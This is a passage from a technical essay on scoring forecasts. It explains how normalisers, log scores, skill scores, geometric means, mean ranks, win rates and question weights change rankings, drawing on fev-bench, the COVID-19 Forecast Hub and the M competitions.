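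The rule needs only the distribution and the outcome, so it can score questions posed in words without past values. It cannot score a point forecast, because the spread is zero. It also fails if a scorer builds the distribution from a language model's repeated answers and the model gives the same round number every time. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm and the divisor prevents the failure, but the constant would need a unit. Bosse and colleagues object that the score is hard to interpret, since it is neither a distance nor a relative error.

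The name "scaled CRPS" can also cause confusion, because a CRPS divided by past changes could go by the same name. Readers should check the formula when researchers report a scaled CRPS, as Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) do in *Dr-CiK*, a benchmark in which AI agents search documents before forecasting.

### The log score and its price

The log score also needs no normaliser when two forecasters answer the same question. If admissions are counted in thousands, every density becomes a thousand times larger and every log score rises by log 1,000, or 6.91. A's score becomes −2.59 and B's −2.34, so B is still ahead by 0.25, which means B gave the outcome 1.28 times as much probability density as A. Bosse and colleagues point out that this gap stays the same under any transformation that keeps the values in order, including the logarithm, so there is no need to choose a scale.

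Changing units doesn't affect the gap between two systems' log scores on the same question, but it does affect the ratio of their scores and any average over different questions. System A's log score is 1.03 times system B's when the question is measured in patients and 1.11 times when it is measured in thousands of patients. A perfect bell-curve forecast has an expected log score of about −10.4 when the standard deviation is 8,000, as on the Bitcoin questions, and 0.9 when it is 0.1, so a system could raise its average by skipping the Bitcoin questions.

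Over the four questions, B leads by an average of 0.12. Suppose B had been surer about Bitcoin and had given a standard deviation of 1,500 dollars instead of 8,000. The outcome would then be four standard deviations from the centre of B's curve. B's CRPS on Bitcoin rises from 3,585 to 5,154, but after division by the typical past change B still leads overall, with 0.38 against A's 0.42. B's log score on Bitcoin falls by 6.0, leaving B behind A by an average of 1.39. The scaled CRPS also puts A first, but only by 0.37. For a bell curve, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the centre, while the CRPS penalty grows in proportion to that distance.

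Proper scores should not push forecasters away from the truth, but they can favour different forecasts when none of the candidates is true. Gneiting and Raftery showed this on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each came from five runs of a weather model, and the actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the differences between the runs implied. They turned the runs into bell curves and looked for the best factor by which to multiply the curves' width. CRPS favoured 1.62 and the log score 2.41, probably because the log score heavily penalised a few forecasts in which the runs nearly agreed but were all wrong. Two improper scores, based on the density itself and on the probability near the outcome, favoured factors of 0.05 and 0.02, which make the forecasts nearly certain.

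If a forecast gives the outcome no probability, the log score is minus infinity. CRPS stays finite, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* acknowledges can seem too lenient. The log score is better for checking whether a system ever rules out what then happens, but worse for a general ranking, because one such failure would outweigh all its other forecasts.

A forecaster can inflate its log score when outcomes are rounded. Statistical offices publish the unemployment rate to one decimal place, so a forecaster can concentrate its probability in narrow spikes at values such as 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. If each spike is a millionth of a percentage point wide, the density at the outcome is 100,000 times higher than for a smooth forecast, and the log score rises by 11.5 without any better knowledge. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this problem arose in a forecasting competition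 in 2005. Scorers can avoid it by using the probability assigned to the published value instead of the density.

### When normalising rewards a dishonest report

A proper score stays proper when it is divided by a number fixed before the outcome, such as the MASE normaliser, a region's population or the last observed value.

The outcome itself does not. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a new virus is equally likely to bring 10,000 or 40,000 patients, and reports a probability p for the lower number. Its CRPS is 30,000(1 − p)² if 10,000 come and 30,000p² if 40,000 come. Dividing by the outcome turns these into 3(1 − p)² and 0.75p², so the expected score is

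1.5(1 − p)² + 0.375p²

The honest report, p = 0.5, gives 0.47, while the minimum, 0.30, is at p = 0.8. The forecaster does best by claiming that the mild outcome is four times as likely as the severe one, because the severe outcome counts a quarter as much.

If a scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by multiplying their true probabilities by that weight and rescaling them to add up to 1. The same reweighting made MAPE reward low forecasts of the floods.

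Dividing by the range of the values in the forecast window has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a series is equally likely to stay within a band of 1 point or to swing over 10 points. The calm outcome then counts ten times as much as the turbulent one, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by giving it a probability of 91 per cent rather than 50. The score therefore favours systems that underestimate turbulence. Dividing by the range of past values instead removes this incentive.

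Weights can also reward overly pessimistic forecasts. Scoring only the years with a major flood gives those years a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A forecaster who thinks a flood has a 5 per cent chance then scores best by predicting one every year. The statistician Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this the forecaster's dilemma, and Bosse and colleagues cite their work when they warn against dividing by the later outcome. A benchmark that draws its questions from the news could have a mild version of the problem, since journalists write more about quantities that have just jumped.

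Taking the logarithm of the finished score also makes it improper. Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 1. When they took logarithms of the data before scoring, the best standard deviation to report was 1, but when they took the logarithm of the CRPS, it was 0.9, so the score rewarded overconfidence.

Scoring can distort AI forecasts through the developers, who may train a system on the score or keep whichever version scores best. The systems themselves are unlikely to distort a forecast on purpose, because they usually don't know how they will be scored.

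### Hedging a skill score

A skill score divides by a benchmark's score, which also depends on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For probability forecasts, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that dividing each forecast's score separately may encourage a good deal of hedging, which means reporting something other than one's belief to improve the expected score. He also found that averaging the scores over a collection of forecasts before dividing leaves only a modest incentive to hedge, which shrinks as the collection grows. Murphy considered the score approximately proper for collections of about 100 forecasts or more.

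For example, suppose the benchmark scores 0.5 on each question under one outcome and 1.5 under the other, and the two are equally likely. With one question, the outcome that gives the benchmark 0.5 has three times the weight of the other, so a forecaster who thinks the two equally likely should report 75 per cent for it. With ten questions, the other nine add about 9 to the denominator, making it 9.5 or 10.5, and the best report is 52.5 per cent. With a hundred questions, it is 50.25 per cent.

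Bosse and colleagues describe skill scores as established practice and largely unproblematic, and the calculation supports this for ratios of large averages, provided that no single question dominates the benchmark's total. If a test averages raw CRPS over unemployment rates and Bitcoin prices before dividing, the Bitcoin questions make up almost all of the denominator, so a hundred questions may offer little more protection than the handful about Bitcoin. Having many forecasts also helps only if they are independent, unlike forecasts of exchange rates that all move with the euro.

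Scorers can avoid both problems by dividing each question's CRPS by a normaliser fixed in advance, averaging the results for each system, and only then dividing that average by the benchmark's. In the example, a benchmark that gave a bell curve centred on the last value, with the same standard deviations as A and B, would have an average scaled CRPS of 0.82. A's skill score would then be 0.48 and B's 0.59.

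## Combining many questions into one ranking

Once every question has a unitless score, the scorer still has to combine each system's scores into one figure. Different averages of the same scores can put different systems first. A's errors relative to the naive forecast were 0.50 on unemployment, 0.60 on admissions, 0.25 on Bitcoin and 0.56 on GDP growth, and B's were 0.25, 0.20, 1.50 and 0.33.

The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 0.48 for A and 0.57 for B, so A comes first. The geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n numbers, is 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B, so B comes first. B also comes first on the median, with 0.29 against 0.53 for A.

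B leads by so much on the median because its Bitcoin forecast hardly affects that score. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so B would still score 0.29 if it had missed the price by 600,000 dollars instead of 6,000. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The scorer discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, often 5 per cent at each end, and averages the rest. With four questions, discarding one value from each end gives the median.

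Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, describe drawbacks of both trimmed averages and medians. Trimming skewed data biases the average by an amount that depends on the sample size as well as the share discarded, so trimmed averages from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. The median of the percentage errors reflects only the better half of the forecasts, so it can improve while the most damaging errors get worse.

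### Arithmetic means favour the benchmark

To compare only A with B, one could leave out the naive forecast and divide one system's errors by the other's. With A as the benchmark, B's relative errors are 0.50, 0.33, 6.00 and 0.60, which average 1.86, so B looks 86 per cent worse. With B as the benchmark, A's relative errors are 2.00, 3.00, 0.17 and 1.67, which average 1.71, so A looks 71 per cent worse.

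This happens because halving an error and doubling it do not cancel in an arithmetic mean. Halving moves the ratio from 1 to 0.5, while doubling moves it from 1 to 2, twice as far. For any positive ratio r, r + 1/r is at least 2, so the mean ratio of B's error to A's plus the mean ratio of A's error to B's is also at least 2. Both means can be above 1, as they are here, but they can never both be below 1, so the arithmetic mean favors whichever system is the benchmark.

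The table gives both kinds of mean for four choices of benchmark. In the second row, the benchmark for admissions is last year's figure for the same week, which missed by 1,000 patients.

| Benchmark | A, arithmetic | B, arithmetic | A, geometric | B, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Last value, but last year's for admissions | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
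| A | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.71 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic mean ranks A first in two rows and B first in the other two. B's geometric mean score is 0.88 times A's in every row.

### Why the geometric mean gives one answer

Let aᵢ be A's absolute error on question i, bᵢ B's, and dᵢ the benchmark's. The geometric mean of A's relative errors is

G(A) = [(a₁/d₁) × (a₂/d₂) × … × (aₙ/dₙ)]^(1/n) = (a₁a₂…aₙ)^(1/n) / (d₁d₂…dₙ)^(1/n)

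B's geometric mean has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

G(B) / G(A) = [(b₁b₂…bₙ) / (a₁a₂…aₙ)]^(1/n)

When two systems are compared by the geometric mean of their error ratios, the benchmark's errors cancel, so the choice of benchmark can't change the ranking or the ratio between the two systems' scores. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for computer performance tests, where testers often divide each machine's running time on a program by a reference machine's. They argued that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

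The same algebra applies to any change that multiplies every system's error on a question by the same number, such as changing the unit or dividing by the typical past change. The geometric mean of the raw errors, which multiplies dollars, patients and percentage points together, is 23.4 for A and 20.6 for B. These figures have no meaningful unit, but their ratio is again 0.88. Quoting Bitcoin in thousands of dollars would divide both by about 5.6 and leave the ratio unchanged. The geometric mean therefore ranks systems the same way whatever the units, without any normaliser.

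The geometric mean removes the effect of the normalisers only if the scorer multiplies the errors question by question. Most time-series benchmarks first take an arithmetic mean over all the series in a dataset and then a geometric mean over datasets, so the normalisers still affect how much each series counts within its dataset. The geometric mean also doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a 10 per cent cut in error counts the same on Bitcoin as on electricity demand, which is easier to forecast.

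### What the geometric mean costs

Errors close to zero have a large effect on a geometric mean. If A had forecast an unemployment rate of 4.4 per cent, exactly the published figure, its error on that question would be zero. Its geometric mean would then also be zero, a perfect score, however badly it did on the other three questions. Exact hits are not rare when statistical offices publish rounded figures and forecasters answer in round numbers. Even without an exact hit, A would have overtaken B by missing unemployment by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, a modest improvement on a question it had already forecast quite well.

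Ranking by a geometric mean also changes which forecast is best to report. It is equivalent to ranking by the average logarithm of the error, which rewards near hits so heavily that the median is no longer the best report. In the flood example, the median is 1 billion dollars, but the best report is e^(−1/2) billion, or about 0.61 billion. The logarithm of the CRPS rewarded overconfidence for the same reason. The problem shrinks when the scorer averages many errors on a dataset before taking the logarithm, because one lucky forecast then has little effect on the average.

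The geometric mean can also improve while the total error grows. Suppose a retailer tests a new forecasting system in ten equally large shops, where the old system's average error is one crate a day. The new system halves the error in nine shops and multiplies it by 100 in the tenth. The geometric mean of the ten ratios is 0.85, which looks like a 15 per cent improvement, but the total error rises from 10 crates a day to 104.5. Critics of the geometric mean in computing made the same objection, because someone who has to run every program cares about total running time.

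Scorers can limit extreme ratios by clipping (winsorizing) them, as Armstrong and Collopy did. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues use limits of 0.01 and 100. With clipping, an exact answer no longer guarantees a perfect total, but the ranking can again depend on the benchmark, as Shchur and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose system C answers one question exactly and misses another by 30, while system D misses both by 1. If the benchmark misses both by 10, C's relative errors are 0.01 (after clipping) and 3, and D's are 0.1 and 0.1. The geometric means are 0.17 for C and 0.10 for D, so D leads. If the benchmark instead misses the first question by only 1, D's relative error on it rises to 1 and its geometric mean to 0.32, while C's geometric mean stays at 0.17, so C leads.

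Limits as wide as 0.01 and 100 should seldom matter when each ratio compares averages over many forecasts. They matter much more for single questions, such as those researchers ask language models, where a forecast can be exactly right.

### Is MASE a mean of ratios too?

Davydenko and Fildes apply the argument against arithmetic means to MASE. Suppose a test has m series. Series i has nᵢ forecasts with a mean absolute error of MAEᵢ, and its normaliser is Qᵢ. If every forecast looks the same distance ahead, averaging the scaled errors over all forecasts gives

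MASE = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₘrₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ), where rᵢ = MAEᵢ / Qᵢ

Each rᵢ is the method's error divided by the naive forecast's error on past data, so MASE is a weighted arithmetic mean of relative errors. If a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on an equally long one, the MASE is (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25, and the method looks 25 per cent worse than the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes conclude that MASE overrates the benchmark.

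They propose the average relative MAE instead, which is the geometric mean of the series' relative MAEs, weighted by nᵢ. In the example it equals 1. If a few series have extreme values, they suggest discarding the top and bottom 5 per cent, and they found that any share between 2 and 10 per cent worked reasonably well.

Their criticism is right if the question is by what factor the method typically improves on the naive forecast, but it is less convincing as an objection to using MASE for rankings. Suppose that an error as large as one typical past change does about the same harm on every series. The method's total loss over the two series is then 2.5 units and the naive forecast's is 2, so the naive forecast did better. Under MASE, forecasters also still get the best expected score by reporting their median. And when scorers use MASE to compare systems A and B, neither is the benchmark,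 so neither gets the benchmark's advantage. The choice of measure depends on whether a test should add up losses or average proportional improvements.

Davydenko and Fildes tried the measures on the consumer-goods manufacturer's sales forecasts. Between March 2004 and July 2007, its experts revised 4,779 of 6,882 forecasts. About 71 per cent of the revisions were upward. These typically raised the forecast by about half, while downward revisions typically cut it by a quarter. The table shows the error before and after revision under several measures. WAPE is calculated for each series and then averaged across the series.

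| Measure | All revisions, before | All revisions, after | Upward revisions, before | Upward revisions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE (per cent) | 48 | 57 | 39 | 62 |
| MAPE, 2 per cent trimmed | 35 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| Median percentage error | 25 | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| WAPE (per cent) | 36 | 37 | 37 | 42 |
| WAPE, 5 per cent trimmed | 33 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
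| Geometric mean of single relative errors | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The experts' revisions make forecasts worse by MAPE but better by the average relative MAE, so a manager's choice of measure could determine whether the experts are told to stop revising. Trimming WAPE changes its result from a slight deterioration to a slight improvement. The measures disagree most about upward revisions, which are harmful by MAPE, of no benefit by MASE and slightly helpful by the average relative MAE. This is probably partly because MAPE is biased towards low forecasts.

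The revisions look 4 percentage points more useful under the geometric mean of single relative errors than under the average relative MAE, probably because dividing the errors one forecast at a time introduces bias.

### Mean rank and win rate

Ranking the systems on each question and averaging their ranks requires no normaliser and limits the effect of extreme errors. B's forecasts are closer than A's to the outcome on unemployment, admissions and growth but further away on Bitcoin, so B's mean rank is 1.25 and A's is 1.75. B's mean rank would still be 1.25 if its Bitcoin forecast had been wrong by a million dollars.

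A system's mean rank depends on which other systems took part. Suppose three more systems enter, with errors on Bitcoin between A's 1,000 dollars and B's 6,000, and do worse than both A and B on the other questions. A's places do not change, so its mean rank is still 1.75. B falls to fifth place on Bitcoin, so its mean rank becomes 2.0. A now leads, although neither system has changed a forecast and B still beats A on three of the four questions. Elections that give candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking have the same weakness, because a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. On live leaderboards, the order of two old systems can reverse in this way as new ones arrive.

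Comparing mean ranks between tests is even less reliable. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, trained a plain transformer, the standard neural network behind language models, to forecast time series and compared many variants on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. In three of their experiments, one variant had the same MASE (0.696) and CRPS (0.480), but its mean rank was 3.38, 3.57 and 3.97 because they ranked it against different variants each time. They tell readers not to compare mean ranks across experiments.

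Mean rank and the geometric mean can also order models differently within a single experiment. Wen and colleagues trained a simple network called MLP-Mixer on the same data. Its geometric mean MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast was 0.745, slightly better than the 0.750 of Toto, a model from the software company Datadog. But its mean rank was worse, at 9.26 against 8.18. MLP-Mixer may have lost narrowly on many tasks and won by a wide margin on a few.

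A win rate is the chance that a system beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen question, with a tie counting as half a win. It contains the same information as a mean rank. With M entrants, a system in place p beats M − p of its M − 1 rivals, and averaging over the questions gives

win rate = (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

In the test with five entrants, A's win rate is 81 per cent and B's is 75. The Elo ratings on chatbot leaderboards also rank systems in order of win rate if every system has answered every question, as Shchur and colleagues prove. They treat Elo as a model in which each system has a strength, and the chance that one system beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The best-fitting strengths make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so a system with more wins has a higher strength. Elo would therefore also rank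 A above B after the three others enter.

Comparing two systems directly avoids this, because the other entrants play no part. But direct comparisons may not produce a ranking. With three questions, A can beat B on two, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. Geometric means computed without clipping cannot produce such a cycle, because the ratio of A to C always equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C.

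Ties also limit the share of forecasts that can beat a baseline. At the consumer-goods company, the experts left 31 per cent of the software's forecasts unrevised, so even if every revision had been an improvement, only 69 per cent of the final forecasts would have been better than the software's. Counting a tie as half a win, as Shchur and colleagues do, raises this maximum to 85 per cent, but the result is still hard to interpret without knowing how many forecasts tied.

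### Two rankings in *fev-bench*

*fev-bench* reports both a win rate and a skill score. Amazon researchers, several of whom also developed Chronos-2, led the work. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 96 datasets on subjects such as energy, retail, health and the economy. A task consists of a dataset, a horizon and a rule for scoring, and each system forecasts up to 20 successive periods in it. The steps are as follows:

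1. For each system and task, calculate the scaled quantile loss or the MASE, averaged over all periods and series.
2. If a system crashes or runs out of time on a task, give it the seasonal naive forecast's score.
3. For the win rate, compare each system with every other one on each task.
4. For the skill score, divide the system's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's, clip the ratio, take the geometric mean over the tasks and subtract it from 1.

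Shchur and colleagues present the skill score as a remedy for the win rate, which ignores how much better one model is than another and changes when new models are added. The table shows results for ten of the 21 systems, based on the scaled quantile loss.

| System | Win rate (per cent) | Place by win rate | Skill score (per cent) | Place by skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4 | 1 | 47.3 | 1 |
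| TiRex | 83.3 | 2 | 42.6 | 2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6 | 3 | 42.2 | 3 |
| FlowState | 73.3 | 4 | 39.9 | 6 |
| Toto | 72.4 | 5 | 40.8 | 5 |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7 | 6 | 41.5 | 4 |
| Ensemble of statistical methods | 45.5 | 12 | 20.7 | 16 |
| CatBoost | 34.4 | 15 | 23.0 | 13 |
| AutoETS | 33.0 | 16 | −26.8 | 19 |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6 | 19 | 0.0 | 18 |

The first three places are the same by both measures. By MASE, TiRex has a higher win rate than TimesFM-2.5 (77.0 per cent against 76.1) but a lower skill score (30.0 against 30.2). These differences are too small to justify preferring either model.

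AutoETS, an automatic exponential-smoothing method, beats a random rival far more often than the seasonal naive forecast does, yet its errors are 27 per cent larger than that forecast's by the geometric mean of their ratios. Very large errors on a few tasks could explain this. If AutoETS matched the seasonal naive forecast on 95 tasks and its error ratio reached the upper limit of 100 on the other five, the geometric mean would be 100^0.05, or 1.26. Its point forecasts are slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast's, with a skill score of 2.3 per cent by MASE, so the very large errors probably come from the ranges it puts around them.

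TabPFN-TS moves in the opposite direction, from sixth by win rate to fourth by skill score. It can use side information known in advance, such as planned promotions, which most of the other pretrained models ignore. On the 42 tasks where the side information changes over time, its skill score was 42.5 per cent with the information and 34.1 per cent without it. Big gains on such tasks raise the skill score, which is based on a geometric mean, but each counts as only one win in the win rate.

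Both figures matter when choosing a system to run unattended. A high win rate with a poor skill score suggests that the system occasionally forecasts very badly, and the reverse suggests that it does very well on only some kinds of task. Neither figure shows which tasks those are.

### How much each question should count

Every average gives each question a weight, even if the scorer didn't choose one. Scorers usually use equal weights, but these can be equal per question, per series, per dataset or per subject. In the running example, two of the four questions are about the economy, one is about health and one is about finance. With equal weights per question, the geometric means of the relative errors are 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B. With equal weights per subject, the scorer first averages the two economic questions, unemployment and growth, and the geometric means become 0.43 for A and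 0.44 for B. A now has the lower error, so the choice of weights can change a ranking even when the scorer uses geometric means.

Some datasets contain far more series than others. *fev-bench* uses the M5 competition's retail data in three tasks (daily, weekly and monthly), each with 30,490 series, while another task has only one series, the Belgian electricity price. Weighting each series equally would give M5 about 70 per cent of the total weight, so Shchur and colleagues weight each task equally. Each series in an M5 task then counts for about a thirty-thousandth as much as the Belgian price.

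Weighting every task equally gives more influence to datasets that supply several tasks. In *It's TIME*, Qiao and colleagues test datasets with frequent observations at three horizons and those with infrequent observations at one, so an hourly dataset can count three times as much as a quarterly one. They also calculate results for individual series, dividing each model's error on a series by the seasonal naive forecast's error before taking the geometric mean. The rankings on groups of series with shared features, such as a strong trend, differ from the overall ranking by task. They call the right level of aggregation an open question and warn against relying on a single leaderboard position.

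Dividing a test evenly between subjects may not balance it. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs time series with text and has ten series in each of 19 subject areas. But 12 of those areas consist of weekly Google search volumes, which therefore make up 63 per cent of the 190 series. Liu and colleagues combine MASE values with a geometric mean. They also report that rankings are quite unstable in tests with fewer than about 20 series, which was the usual size of earlier benchmarks of this kind.

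The choice of weights has less effect in *fev-bench*. Of its 96 datasets, 26 are about energy and only five about nature, so equal weights per subject make a nature dataset count roughly five times as much as an energy one. When Shchur and colleagues ranked twelve systems by win rate with these weights, the order changed little and the top three stayed the same. Weighting by how often the series are observed moved some systems further. The win rate of the ensemble of statistical methods rose from 45.5 to 52.7 per cent, overtaking that of a neural network trained separately on each task. This suggests that older methods are more competitive on monthly, quarterly and yearly data, of which the benchmark has little.

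Skill can depend on the kind of question as well as its subject. Some events in *WhatIf-Bench*'s simulations repeat one from the simulated system's history, while others go beyond anything in it. Ashok and colleagues found skill scores of 48 to 85 per cent on repeated events and −7 to 50 per cent on new ones. An AI's overall score therefore depends on the mix of the two in the test, and an operator preparing for an unprecedented heatwave should look only at the scores on new events.

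If we know how much harm errors on each question do, we can weight the questions accordingly. Davydenko and Fildes mention weighting products by their profitability, and the organisers of the M5 competition weighted them by sales revenue. An investor could similarly weight economic indicators using Zhao and colleagues' estimates of how strongly share prices react to each one. In the running example, B leads on scaled errors as long as Bitcoin has less than about 40 per cent of the weight and the other three questions share the rest equally. A fund that mostly holds Bitcoin should therefore prefer A, and a hospital or a finance ministry should prefer B.

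### When systems skip questions

All these averages assume that every system answered every question. But programs crash, research teams miss a week, and language models sometimes return no usable number. If the scorer averages only the answers that arrive, a system can improve its average by skipping hard questions.

Substituting the benchmark's score, as *fev-bench* does, removes most of this incentive. A system with a skill score of 40 per cent loses by failing on a task, because it gets 0 there, but a system that is worse than the benchmark gains. AutoETS exceeded the six-hour time limit on three tasks and got a skill score of 0 on them, which is better than its overall score. The effect is small because it failed on only three of 100 tasks. The ensemble failed on four, which lowered its skill score by about one point, assuming it would have done as well on them as on the rest.

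Shchur and colleagues treat tasks that a model may have seen in training in a similar way. Developers report which datasets they trained on, and the benchmark replaces the model's results on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model. This affected 28 of the 100 tasks for Salesforce's Moirai-2.0, so the two models' skill scores, 39.3 and 38.9 per cent, are closer than they might otherwise be. Dropping such tasks for one model would mean comparing models on different tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new entry. Shchur and colleagues checked their ranking by leaving out Moirai-2.0 and dropping the ten tasks reported for any other model. The order of the remaining models did not change.

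The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many research teams, had far more missing forecasts, because teams joined at different times and did not all cover every state. Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated its forecasts of deaths with a measure called pairwise relative skill. For every pair of models, they took only the forecasts that both had made and divided one model's average weighted interval score by the other's. They then took the geometric mean of each model's ratios to all the models, and divided it by the same figure for a naive baseline, so the baseline scores 1 and lower is better.

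Suppose a system E joins the running example but answers only the questions on admissions and growth, with scaled errors of 0.40 and 0.50. The table compares four ways of scoring it, with the naive forecast as the baseline. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Method | A | B | E | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scaled error on the questions answered | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| The same, divided by the naive forecast's on those questions | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
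| Pairwise relative skill | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty-adjusted error | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

E has the best plain average and the best ratio to the naive forecast, but B beat it on both questions that E answered. Pairwise relative skill uses that direct comparison and ranks B first. When some models skip questions, a model's result depends on the other entrants because it includes the model's ratios to all of them. If every model answers every question, the result reduces to the ratio of the model's average score to the baseline's, which doesn't depend on the other entrants.

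Difficulty adjustment assumes that a system's score on a question is the sum of a number for the system, a number for the question and chance. The scorer finds the numbers that best fit all the available scores and ranks the systems by their numbers. A, B and the naive forecast answered all four questions, so E and B can each be compared with the average of those three. On the two questions E answered, the three had an average scaled error of 0.75, and E's was 0.30 lower. On all four questions, their average was 0.78, and B's was 0.31 lower. B therefore ranks just ahead of E, although E gets almost as much credit for two answers as B gets for four.

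The adjustment assumes that a system's advantage is the same on every question, which is doubtful here because B is better than A on unemployment and much worse on Bitcoin. Pairwise relative skill also extrapolates from the questions two systems share to the rest. Both methods can correct for a system answering easier questions than its rivals, but not for it skipping the questions it was especially bad at. If E skipped Bitcoin because it could not forecast the price well, every figure for E in the table overstates its skill.

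## What the M competitions found about error measures

Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and changing groups of colleagues have run six forecasting competitions, known as M1 to M6, in which many methods forecast the same quantities. Such contests were controversial at first, as Hyndman recalls in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. The M competitions are good evidence on error measures because the organisers and their critics have scored the same forecasts in several ways.

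| Competition | What the entrants forecast | Main score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series | MAPE, among several | None, because the order depended on the measure |
| M2 (1993) | 29 company and economic series | MAPE | No clear winner |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 series, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly | sMAPE, among several | Theta |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly | Average of relative sMAPE and relative MASE | Slawek Smyl |
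| M5 (2020) | 42,840 series of Walmart's daily sales | Squared scaled errors weighted by sales value | YeonJun Im |
| M6 (2022–2023) | Relative returns of 100 financial assets | Probability score and investment returns | Filip Staněk |

### M1 and M2

The M1 organisers relied mainly on MAPE but also reported mean ranks and how often each method beat a benchmark. One of their main conclusions was that the methods ranked differently on different measures.

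M2 was much smaller and ran in real time, with entrants revising their forecasts as new data arrived. Some of the data were confidential, so the organisers disguised them by multiplying them by constants. This changes the unit of a series but not its percentage or scaled errors. However, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, doubt that entrants had a fair chance to use their own judgement on the disguised data.

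### Armstrong and Collopy's test of six measures

Armstrong and Collopy used M1 to test which error measures evaluators should trust. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series about companies, industries, national economies and populations, along with the competing methods' forecasts. They divided each set into five groups with the same mix of subjects and ranked 11 methods on the annual series and 13 on the quarterly ones.

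Besides RMSE and MAPE, they tested the median percentage error, the geometric mean and median of errors relative to the naive forecast's, and "Percent Better", the share of forecasts that were more accurate than the naive forecast. The table gives their main results.

| Measure | Reliability | Series needed | Agreement with consensus | Protection against outliers | Sensitivity | Relevance to decisions |
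|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 | 0.62 | Poor | Good | Good |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 | 0.90 | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Median percentage error | 0.40 | 55 | 0.89 | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Geometric mean relative error | 0.53 | 18 | 0.89 | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Median relative error | 0.58 | 19 | 0.88 | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 | Good | Poor | Poor |

Reliability is the average correlation between a measure's rankings of the methods on two different groups of series. The next column shows how many annual series a measure needs to rank one-year-ahead forecasts as reliably as Percent Better does with 18 series. The consensus is a method's average rank across all six measures, calculated on the full set of series. The last three columns show the researchers' judgements.

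Percent Better gave the most repeatable rankings but agreed poorly with the consensus, probably because it ignores the size of the errors. A method that narrowly beats the naive forecast on most series and fails badly on the rest will consistently score well on Percent Better. RMSE had the lowest agreement of all, but the test was somewhat unfair to it because every measure contributed to the consensus, and RMSE was the only one based on squared errors, while three of the others used the same comparison with the naive forecast.

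The number of series mattered as much as the choice of measure. A larger test removes much of the disagreement between measures, but not all of it. With 18 annual series, the average correlation between the rankings by two measures was 0.34, and the rankings by RMSE and by the median relative error had a correlation of −0.31. With all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68. The correlation between the rankings by the median percentage error and by the geometric mean relative error rose from 0.40 to 0.97, but the correlation between those by RMSE and by Percent Better was still only 0.29.

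Armstrong and Collopy recommended different error measures for tuning a model and for choosing among methods. For tuning, they recommended the geometric mean relative error with extreme ratios clipped, because it responds to small improvements, while a median often doesn't change when a few forecasts get better. *fev-bench* now uses a similar measure for its skill score. For choosing among methods, they recommended the median relative error when there are few series and the median percentage error when there are many, because percentages are more relevant to decisions. They advised against using RMSE across series at all.

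They also ranked the methods in small samples by the consensus of all six measures. On quarterly data, the consensus ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the full-set ranking by median percentage error, compared with 0.41 for the geometric mean relative error alone. On annual data, where single measures were already fairly reliable, the consensus did slightly worse, at 0.81 against 0.85.

### M3 under three measures

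M3 had three times as many series as M1, and its organisers favoured sMAPE. The winning method, Theta, extends about half of a series' past trend. Hyndman and Koehler later advised against every measure used in M1 and M3, and re-scored four of the M3 methods with MASE.

The table compares the official sMAPE of seven M3 entries with the MAPE and MASE of the same forecasts. All but Theta came from commercial software. MASE here normalises errors by past seasonal changes.

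| Entry | sMAPE (per cent) | MAPE (per cent) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 17.42 | 1.39 |
| ForecastPro | 13.19 | 18.00 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX | 13.49 | 17.35 | 1.42 |
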